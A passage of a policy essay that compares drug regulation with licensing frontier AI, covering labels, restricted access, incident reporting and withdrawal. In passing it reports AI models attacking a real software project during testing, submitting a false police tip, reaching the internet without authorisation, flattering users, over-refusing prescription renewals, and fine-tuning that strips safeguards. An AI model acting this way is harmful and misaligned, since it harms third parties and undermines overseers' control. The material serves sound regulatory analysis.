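|---|---|---|---|
| Further training to correct errors | Yes | Simulated conversations, harmful requests, dangerous abilities | A failure rate or ability above its limit |
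| A stricter safety filter | Yes, with immediate release in an emergency | Harmful requests, and harmless ones the chatbot should answer | Too many refusals of harmless requests |
| Different chips or a compressed model | Yes | All the original tests, because rounding can change answers | A loss larger than the plan allows |
| Permission to send emails or spend money | No | New tests of the chatbot as an agent | The change itself |
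| A new model trained from scratch | No | All the original tests and a new search for dangerous abilities | The change itself |
| Advertising the chatbot for diagnosis | No | Studies of diagnosis | The change itself |

The developer would need enough test conversations to show that an update is not noticeably worse than the original. A standard approximation for the number needed with each version is

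*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p* / *d*².

Here *p* is the original failure rate and *d* is the increase the regulator wants to rule out. The 1.96 keeps the chance of passing an update that is worse by *d* to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an equally good update an 80% chance of passing. If the original fails once in 1,000 conversations and the regulator wants to rule out an increase of a fifth, *n* is about 390,000.

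The plan would probably cover many kinds of failure. With 20 independent kinds, an equally good update would pass every test only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Replacing 0.84 with 2.58 raises that chance to about 90%, but it also raises *n* to about a million. A developer that can simulate conversations could run that many, although it would need more if the conversations resembled one another. Monthly updates are therefore not a decisive objection to licensing, at least for common failures.

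For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, however, even the test with an 80% chance of passing would need about 390 million conversations for each version of the model. A developer could not realistically repeat such a test every month, which supports the critics' argument.

A developer's version numbers would be a poor guide to which updates need a new application. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working alone, despite the small change in version number. The plan should therefore require a new application when a model gains significant abilities, whatever the developer calls the update. The developer would also have to look for abilities it did not intend to add, such as predicting instability in the FDA's example.

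Some companies might not know that their product has changed, because another company updates the model behind it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates. The agency is considering requirements ranging from keeping internal records of a change to getting authorisation before making it. Innolitics has suggested repeating a performance test every night. A small nightly test could catch a large change quickly but would miss a slight increase in a rare failure. A contract requiring the model's developer to give notice, or to keep the old version available, would be more reliable.

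### Changes made by other people

A customer may change a model after its developer has tested it. Under the eCFR rule for medical devices, a seller who intends a device for uses its supplier did not intend must label it for those uses. AI law could similarly make a customer responsible for a model it fine-tunes to give medical advice.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when the customer doesn't intend it to. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safeguards. Training on ordinary, harmless data weakened them too, though less. Models and defences have changed since then, but the finding supports the critics' claim that test results for the original model may not apply to altered copies. When the fine-tuning takes place on the developer's own servers, supporters can reasonably answer that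 the licence could require the developer to repeat the safety tests on each altered copy before the customer can use it.

Added tools are harder to control because customers can connect a model to almost any software through its programming interface. Claude Mythos 5 could attack a real software project in July only because it had live internet access, and a failure rate measured in an ordinary chatbot would have revealed little about that risk. A regulator could approve low-risk tools, such as those that only search for information, as a group and require a separate licence for tools that can spend money or alter other people's systems. The FDA is still asking how tool use and long chains of actions should affect its standards for medical agents.

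Models with public weights are the hardest case because anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot force users to install an update. The regulator would need to decide before the weights are published, after testers had fine-tuned the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities, because some users will do the same. This supports licensing the trained model, but it also supports the critics, since no later condition could reliably bind every copy. Companies that used a public model for a high-risk purpose could still need a licence for that use. One advantage they would have over companies that rent access to a model is that nobody else could change the copy they had tested.

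## Whether labels and restricted access can limit the remaining risk

A licence for a stated use does not stop people from using a product badly. Drug regulators try to limit the remaining harm by warning doctors and patients. They also restrict who may supply or receive a few dangerous drugs.

### What a drug label contains

The full label of a US prescription drug is a long document written mainly for doctors. It covers the approved uses and doses, the people who should not take the drug, its serious risks, its interactions with other drugs, and the main trial results. Tables show how often each common side effect occurred with the drug and with the comparison treatment. In 2006 the FDA added a half-page summary at the top because doctors found the full text hard to use.

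The company drafts the label and submits it with its application. FDA reviewers check each claim against the trial data and send back changes, and the two sides may exchange versions until shortly before the decision. The company has reason to want broad uses and mild warnings, because the label limits what it can advertise. But the FDA can withhold approval until it is satisfied with the text. Its leverage after approval was weaker until 2007, when Congress let it order new safety warnings. A company now has 30 days to propose new wording or object. If talks fail, the agency can impose its own text.

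The strongest warning on a drug label is the boxed warning, which appears at the top inside a black border. The FDA uses it mainly for risks of death or serious injury that a doctor should weigh before prescribing the drug, or can reduce by using it correctly.

### Whether warnings change what doctors do

In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in people with certain illnesses or prescriptions. The maker also wrote to doctors. Walter Smalley and colleagues examined records from three health programmes to see what share of cisapride users had such an illness or prescription. Between the year before the warning and the year after, the share fell from 26% to 24% in one programme, from 30% to 28% in another and from 60% to 58% in the third. The maker ended ordinary sales in 2000.

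In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings and found that some had large, rapid effects on how doctors used a drug, while many had a delayed effect or none. Advice to monitor patients can be especially easy to ignore. After the FDA warned that newer antipsychotics could cause diabetes, Elaine Morrato and colleagues found that the warning made no measurable difference to blood sugar testing in three state Medicaid programmes, where about 27% of patients starting these drugs had a test.

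A warning can also discourage treatment that would have helped. In October 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients, and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drugs and 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients closely, not to stop treating them.

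Christine Lu and colleagues estimated in 2014 that, after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents fell by about 31% relative to the previous trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. They used poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, and found no change in completed suicides. Critics replied that these poisonings are a poor proxy and that other data showed no such rise. Glen Spielmans and colleagues defended the warnings in 2020, arguing that randomised trials are better evidence than population-wide trends. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the better-designed studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and that suicide deaths had increased.

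Both sides may be right. The drugs can increase suicidal thoughts in some young patients, and a warning about that can still do net harm if it deters others from effective treatment. The fall in prescriptions is much better established than the effect on suicide, which has many other causes. This is a reason to test the effects of AI warnings before requiring them everywhere. A chatbot that constantly warned people not to trust its medical answers might deter some from seeking urgent care it had correctly recommended.

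### A drug that came back

Natalizumab, a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis, shows how regulators can add restrictions when a warning is not enough. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014) gives the history from inside the FDA. The agency granted the drug accelerated approval in November 2004, based on one year of data. Natalizumab had cut relapses by about 68% compared with a placebo, far more than existing treatments did.

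In February 2005 the FDA received two reports of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal brain infection that the common JC virus causes when the immune system is weak. Biogen Idec, the drug's maker, suspended sales and trials. By then about 7,000 patients had received at least one dose.

The trials before approval had found no cases, but only about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more at that point (FDA, 2005). By the rule of three, the risk could have been as high as 1 in 370. That bound applied only to the first year or so of treatment, and both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years.

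Biogen Idec re-examined its trial patients and found one more case, in someone with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. That made three cases in about 3,000 people, or 1 in 1,000. In March 2006 patients told the FDA's outside advisers that they understood the drug could kill them and wanted it anyway. The advisers unanimously supported returning it to the market.

Natalizumab went back on sale in June 2006 with a boxed warning and a restricted distribution programme called TOUCH. Doctors generally had to reserve it for patients whom other drugs had not helped, and could not combine it with other treatments for multiple sclerosis. Only certified providers could prescribe it, and only to enrolled patients who had received counselling about the risk. Doctors had to check each patient after three months, and then after six months and every six months from then on. The company also had to follow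 5,000 patients for five years.

Despite the restrictions, two new cases of the infection appeared in Europe in 2008. Both patients were taking natalizumab alone, so avoiding combinations had not removed the danger. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases worldwide. The risk was also higher than estimated in 2006. Gary Bloomgren and colleagues counted 212 cases among about 99,600 patients by early 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000.

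By then doctors could tell which patients were most at risk. In January 2012 the FDA authorised a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus and added the result to the label as a risk factor. Bloomgren and colleagues estimated the risk for patients without antibodies at no more than 0.09 per 1,000. Temple gives these rates for patients with antibodies:

| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immune-suppressing drugs | Earlier immune-suppressing drugs |
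|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 3 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
| 49–72 months | 7 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

A patient without antibodies could therefore take the drug at a small fraction of the average risk, while one in the highest-risk group could consider switching to another drug. The average rate of 2.1 per 1,000 overstated the first patient's risk and understated the second's. Researchers learned this while restricted distribution kept the drug available, and a permanent ban would have prevented them from learning it.

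### Lifting a restriction

Clozapine is often the most effective drug for schizophrenia when others have failed, but it can severely reduce the number of white blood cells and leave patients open to fatal infections. From its US approval in 1989, pharmacies could supply it only with evidence of recent blood tests. A later restricted distribution programme required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol.

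The FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the programme in February 2025 and ended it on 13 June. FDA (2025) describes the review behind the decision, in which the agency and several partners studied 20 years of data to find out whether the danger, doctors' knowledge of it, or their monitoring had changed since 1989. The danger remained, especially in the first 18 weeks of treatment, but more doctors understood it. Patients and carers also told the FDA's advisers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

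Clozapine's boxed warning remains, and the FDA still recommends regular blood tests. However, prescribers are now solely responsible for judging whether the drug is appropriate (Kuntz, 2025, *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS*). Morrato's findings suggest some doctors may test less when testing is only recommended, so the FDA needs to keep watching for infections.

An AI regulator could use the same three questions to decide when to relax a restriction, but it would need to do so in far less than 36 years, because most models would be obsolete long before anyone had comparable evidence. It would therefore need to set a review date at the start.

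### How a system card differs from a label

The closest thing a frontier model has to a drug label is its system card, the document in which the developer reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The two differ in important ways:

| | Drug label | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The company, with changes from the FDA | The developer |
| Who must approve the text | The FDA | Nobody |
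| What rates it gives | Side effects in trials, usually beside a comparison group | Results on tests the developer chose, often beside earlier models |
| Whether it limits sales | Yes, the company may not promote other uses | Usually not |
| Main readers | Doctors and pharmacists | Researchers, journalists and some business customers |

System cards face some outside checks. Evaluators sometimes contribute their own findings, and California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk. But no official can make a developer add a missing test or move an alarming result to the first page.

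Many of the percentages in system cards are scores on difficult prompts, which do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's forecasts of failures per 100,000 replies are closer to a drug label's table of side effects. A regulator could require developers to publish such rates for each major use and correct them after release.

Few ordinary users are likely to read a system card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Shorter documents also get little attention. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms of service should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed a clause that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

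A warning inside the conversation would be harder to miss, but people may learn to ignore that too. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts on their computers. A developer should therefore save such warnings for situations where they matter most, and measure whether users act on them. Changing the model to remove a danger, where the developer can do so, is more reliable than warning about it.

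### Releasing a model only to selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that could use the model to find flaws in important software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these early users had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which first had to meet security requirements.

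This resembles restricted distribution for drugs. Anthropic gave the model to users who could benefit most, kept it from the general public and widened access in stages. By November it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.2, to cybersecurity and biology organisations that passed its checks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps these customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its help in dangerous areas.

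Limiting the number of users can greatly reduce deliberate misuse. If one user in 10,000 would misuse a model, a release to a million people would reach about 100 such users, while a release to 200 people chosen at random would have only about a 2% chance of reaching any. Giving access to organisations raises the risk because they have many employees, but vetting should lower it.

Vetting users does much less to prevent harm they do not intend. In July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project when the UK's AISI was only testing the model. A licence for a powerful agent would therefore also need to limit what the agent can reach.

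The restriction may also be short-lived. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The FDA can impose the same restrictions on every company that sells a dangerous drug, but Anthropic cannot restrict its competitors. Its limited release mainly gave defenders time to fix their software.

Anthropic also chose the users and conditions itself, whereas the FDA had to approve them for natalizumab. But governments can intervene. The US used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5 and later let Anthropic restore it for some US organisations. Executive Order 14409 also has its own category of "trusted partners". After the release of Mythos Preview, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", MeriTalk reported. Matching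 access to the evidence, as the FDA did with natalizumab, seems a more realistic aim.

### Utah's experiment with AI prescriptions

Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe medicines. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that agrees to conditions, and in January 2026 it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The system cannot start a new treatment or renew controlled substances. A doctor must approve every renewal at first, but later the company will check only 10% of cases, and after that a random sample.

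Accounts differ on when the first stage ends. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) gives the threshold as 250 patients, while Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The difference matters because an AI that handles blood pressure drugs well might still be bad at renewing antidepressants, and only the per-category threshold requires evidence about both.

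Doctronic was still in the first stage after seven months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so an independent review the state has begun will be more informative.

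Utah set pass marks for another company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review Legion's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, with a pass mark of 99%, and then check monthly samples. Doctronic's 91% would be well below the 98% mark.

The first stage works much like the FDA's test for medical gloves. Legion passes if doctors disagree with no more than four of its first 250 decisions. Its chance of passing is about 89% if doctors would disagree with 1% of its decisions in the long run, 44% if they would disagree with 2%, and 13% if they would disagree with 3%. The test can catch a system that is often wrong, but it provides little evidence about rare and dangerous mistakes. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not occur in the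 first 250 cases, and doctors who later check only a sample would miss most of the errors that did occur.

Utah's October 2026 agreement with Nolla Health goes further because it lets an AI start new treatments, which normally requires a diagnosis. The AI can prescribe topical acne treatments from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If none of the first 100 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That would be far too little evidence for a dangerous drug, but it is more reasonable here because the state has limited the AI to fairly safe treatments.

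In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the Doctronic programme's immediate suspension, saying that the state had not consulted it and that patients could stay on unsuitable medicines for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The state kept the programme going and later formed a working group with the board. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But doctors were still approving every renewal, so this is weak evidence about what the AI would do alone.

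### Who is responsible after a warning

A warning can shift responsibility as well as reduce harm. In most US states, a prescription drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn by adequately informing the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. This rule depends on having a prescriber, which most chatbot users lack.

Government approval can also protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. The US Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that he could not sue under state law over the device's design or label, because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval and Congress had barred states from adding different requirements. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. The protection mostly does not extend to devices cleared through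 a 510(k), the route nearly all AI-enabled devices have taken.

The court treated drugs differently in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA-approved label mentioned this danger, but a jury decided the warning was too weak. The court upheld the verdict 6 to 3, partly because the company could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA. It also noted that drug makers know more about their products than the agency does, especially when new risks emerge after approval.

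That reasoning fits frontier models well, because a developer sees failures before a regulator does and can change its model or warnings within days. If a licence blocked lawsuits, the developer would have less reason to act on those failures. But juries in different states might demand conflicting safeguards, and a developer might respond with so many warnings that users ignored them all. A law could let people sue while giving some protection to developers that promptly report and fix failures.

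Responsibility is harder to assign when a doctor works with an AI. Vaidya reported that some healthcare providers want developers to be held responsible for generative AI devices. Their case is strongest for faults that a doctor has no practical way to detect, and weaker when a doctor ignores a clear warning or uses the product on patients it was not intended for.

Drug Topics (2026) reports that in Utah, a Doctronic doctor will remain the named prescriber even after the AI starts deciding alone. That doctor could be responsible for a decision that no human has reviewed. Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable for problems the system causes, and it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not settled whether a company behind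 such an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. A frontier licence could include the same condition, so that a developer could not avoid paying for a failure by warning of it in a document that few users read.

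## Whether monitoring after release can catch what testing missed

Warnings and restrictions can only address known dangers. The FDA learned of natalizumab's link to a fatal brain infection from two reports it received three months after approving the drug. Regulators expect surprises like this, so they keep collecting evidence while a drug is on sale. An AI regulator could do the same and accept less certain test results in return, provided that someone notices a model's failures and can stop them.

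### How reports reach the FDA

US doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA through a service called MedWatch, but the law does not require them to. Drug companies must report the adverse events they learn of, within 15 days if the event is serious and missing from the label, and periodically otherwise. An adverse event is any harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it, so a company cannot wait for proof that its drug was the cause. The FDA has long kept these reports in a database called FAERS.

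Reports about devices go into a separate database, MAUDE. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act urgently to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices within ten working days.

### Finding a signal among the reports

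Analysts search the drug reports for harms that appear unusually often with one drug. One simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose that the database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The ratio compares liver failure's share of the reports for the new drug with its share for all other drugs:

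PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 4% / 1% = 4.

In 2001 Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis proposed treating a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a standard statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. A signal is a reason to investigate. It does not mean that the new drug quadruples the risk of liver failure, because the database does not record how many people took each drug.

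The ratio can also change when the risk does not. If news coverage led doctors to report twice as many of the liver failures they saw, *a* would rise to 80 and the ratio to 7.7. If instead the drug also caused a rash that led to 1,000 more reports, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2, although just as many patients would have liver failure.

### How many harms nobody reports

In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies had looked for drug side effects without relying on a reporting system, then checked how many had been reported to one. The median share that went unreported was 94%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, it was still 85%.

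If doctors overlook every kind of harm equally, the ratio stays about the same, but there may be too few reports for anyone to notice the harm. Suppose that a drug seriously harms 1 in every 10,000 users and doctors report 6% of cases. The first 100,000 users would include about ten cases, and the chance of getting the three reports that Evans and colleagues required would be only about 2%. With a million users the chance would be about 94%, but by then the drug would have seriously harmed about 100 people.

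Too many reports can also mislead. The FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 2010 and then received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding with dabigatran, because it was new, than with warfarin, an old drug with the same well-known danger.

The FDA compared bleeding among new users of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, using a pilot version of Sentinel, a network that covers the health records of many millions of people. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format, run programs the FDA sends them, and return only summary results. Mary Ross Southworth and colleagues found that serious bleeding was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran, but they did not adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of Medicare patients adjusted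 for such differences and found less bleeding in the skull with dabigatran but more in the stomach and intestines.

### The heart attacks that reports could not reveal

Merck began selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs, in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, heart attacks were about four times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added information about the risk to the label in 2002.

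The answer came from a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. The estimate is rough because it applies the increased risk seen in trials to everyone who took the drug, but the harm was clearly large.

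Individual reports were poorly suited to detecting the heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx. Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, and a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a painkiller. In 2007, largely because of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build the monitoring system that became Sentinel. AI could cause harms that are similarly hard to detect. If a popular chatbot made depression slightly more common among its users, few of them would know that the chatbot had affected them, and a system that relied on incident reports would probably miss the increase.

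### Late discoveries and unfinished studies

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a significant safety problem. Altogether there were three withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings and 59 other safety alerts. Problems were more common among drugs that had received accelerated approval.

Testing missed something important about nearly a third of the drugs, which suggests that monitoring is essential. Monitoring also seems slow. For drugs that had a problem, the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years, by which time most frontier models would be obsolete.

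Companies also leave many promised studies unfinished. Carpenter and Ezell report that in Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg's review of 85 commitments, mentioned earlier, companies had fulfilled 26 after five years and submitted results for another eight. For the other 51, or 60%, the FDA had nothing to review. An AI regulator that accepted a promise of later studies would therefore need a deadline after which the licence lapsed.

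### What is known about AI devices

Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI-enabled medical devices to only 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023, and nearly all of the reports concerned a handful of products. The lack of reports on the other devices is more likely because users often fail to recognise or report errors than because the devices are very safe. The reporting form was designed for equipment that breaks, but a program does not obviously break when it becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed.

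The reports that do arrive can be hard to interpret. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and that another 148 did not contain enough information to tell.

Recalls provide better evidence. A device recall is often a correction, such as a software update, rather than a return to the factory. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, some repeatedly, for 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation, which suggests that more testing before authorisation would have prevented some of them.

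### What AI developers must report

Frontier AI developers now have reporting duties too, but these cover far fewer events:

| Law | What to report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
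| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York can seek $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each one after that.

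According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database, there are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

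The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, uses the same definitions.

If a chatbot's medical advice killed one person, the developer would probably not have to report it in either state. The developer might have to report it under EU law, which counts even one death that an AI system causes, directly or indirectly, as a serious incident. The EU duty applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

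A drug company must report a single serious and unexpected reaction even if it doubts that its drug was responsible. The state AI laws set a much higher threshold for reporting, so regulators will receive too few reports to find patterns with a measure like the proportional reporting ratio.

The public will see little of what regulators receive. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state may remove trade secrets even from the versions it shares with legislators (CalMatters, 2025). California will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027, and New York from 2028. It is also unclear what consequences a report will have (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Singer and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and note that the state still has to decide how to sort through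 the information.

Both state deadlines also start only once the developer knows about an incident. A developer that notices nothing has nothing to report.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

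The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that this happened on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police complained that the company took months to tell them.

This was an easy case for monitoring in some respects, because Anthropic was running the model itself and so had the records and no customer's privacy to protect. Yet the tip went unnoticed for about two months. The spam filter that prevented harm also hid the evidence from the police, so they could not have reported it, and an incident-reporting system that depended on victims would have recorded nothing.

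SB 53 would not have required a report either, since the tip fits none of the four kinds of incident the law covers. Anthropic found it, told the police and published an account anyway. That is evidence of the company's openness, but a regulator could not assume that every developer would do the same.

An 81-day delay is short compared with the 4.2 years that Downing and colleagues found for drugs, but long for software that can repeat a mistake thousands of times a day. One case also cannot show what share of incidents developers detect, because nobody can count the ones they missed.

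### What a developer's records can reveal

An AI developer often has a record of what its model wrote and did, which it can search again whenever it learns of a new kind of failure, while a drug company cannot go back and watch what happened inside each patient. Anthropic searched its records after the cases of unauthorised access described earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Finding a shared cause like this could take drug investigators months.

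The number of conversations also makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose a model has a billion conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 10 million, which is 100 failures a day. An automated monitor that checks 1% of conversations and recognises 80% of failures would catch about 0.8 a day on average and have a 91% chance of catching at least one within three days. As with tests before release, though, staff would have to pick out the real failures from many false alarms.

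Detecting a failure helps only if someone responds to it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company did not step in. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

Many harms also occur after the conversation ends. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that chest pain can wait, and they have a heart attack, neither the developer nor the hospital has a record of both the advice and the heart attack. Sentinel can connect a prescription with a later diagnosis because insurers pay for both. No comparable network connects chatbot conversations with health records, and many users would object to one.

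Privacy also limits what developers can inspect. Under some business contracts, the developer stores none of the customer's conversations. Others allow storage for a short time, such as Anthropic's 30-day default for Mythos 5.2 customers. If a 30-day limit had applied to the Philadelphia test, the record would have disappeared in mid-August, well before Anthropic told the police.

As a compromise based on Sentinel, a regulator could send each developer a program that counts a particular kind of failure. The developer would run it on its own servers and return only the totals, which would protect users' privacy better than handing over their conversations. The regulator would still need audits to check that the developer had run the program on all the relevant records, and the program could not count failures in conversations that nobody had kept.

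### Withdrawing a model

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in standard tests, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. Users complained, and within two days OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. By contrast, the drug Makena stayed on sale for about four years after a trial found no benefit.

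This is strong evidence that monitoring can make up for some gaps in testing. However, the flattery was obvious and affected a huge number of people, so users spotted it quickly. A flaw that made the model slightly worse at recognising heart attacks would produce far fewer complaints. Suddenly withdrawing a model can also do harm if hospitals or businesses depend on it, so a regulator might require developers to keep an older version ready.

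None of this works for a model with public weights. The developer also cannot see the model's failures on other people's computers. Hosting sites can remove a model, but that does little once people have copied it. In August 2024 the company Runway removed an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from its page on the hosting site Hugging Face, but other people's copies remained available.

### When withdrawal can replace testing

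Economists have studied how much testing a regulator should require if it can withdraw a product later. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) considers a product that is either good or bad for society, although at first nobody knows which. The probability that it is good, given the evidence so far, is *q*. Tests before release cost money, and their results gradually move *q* up or down. After release, ordinary use provides more evidence at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm until someone withdraws it.

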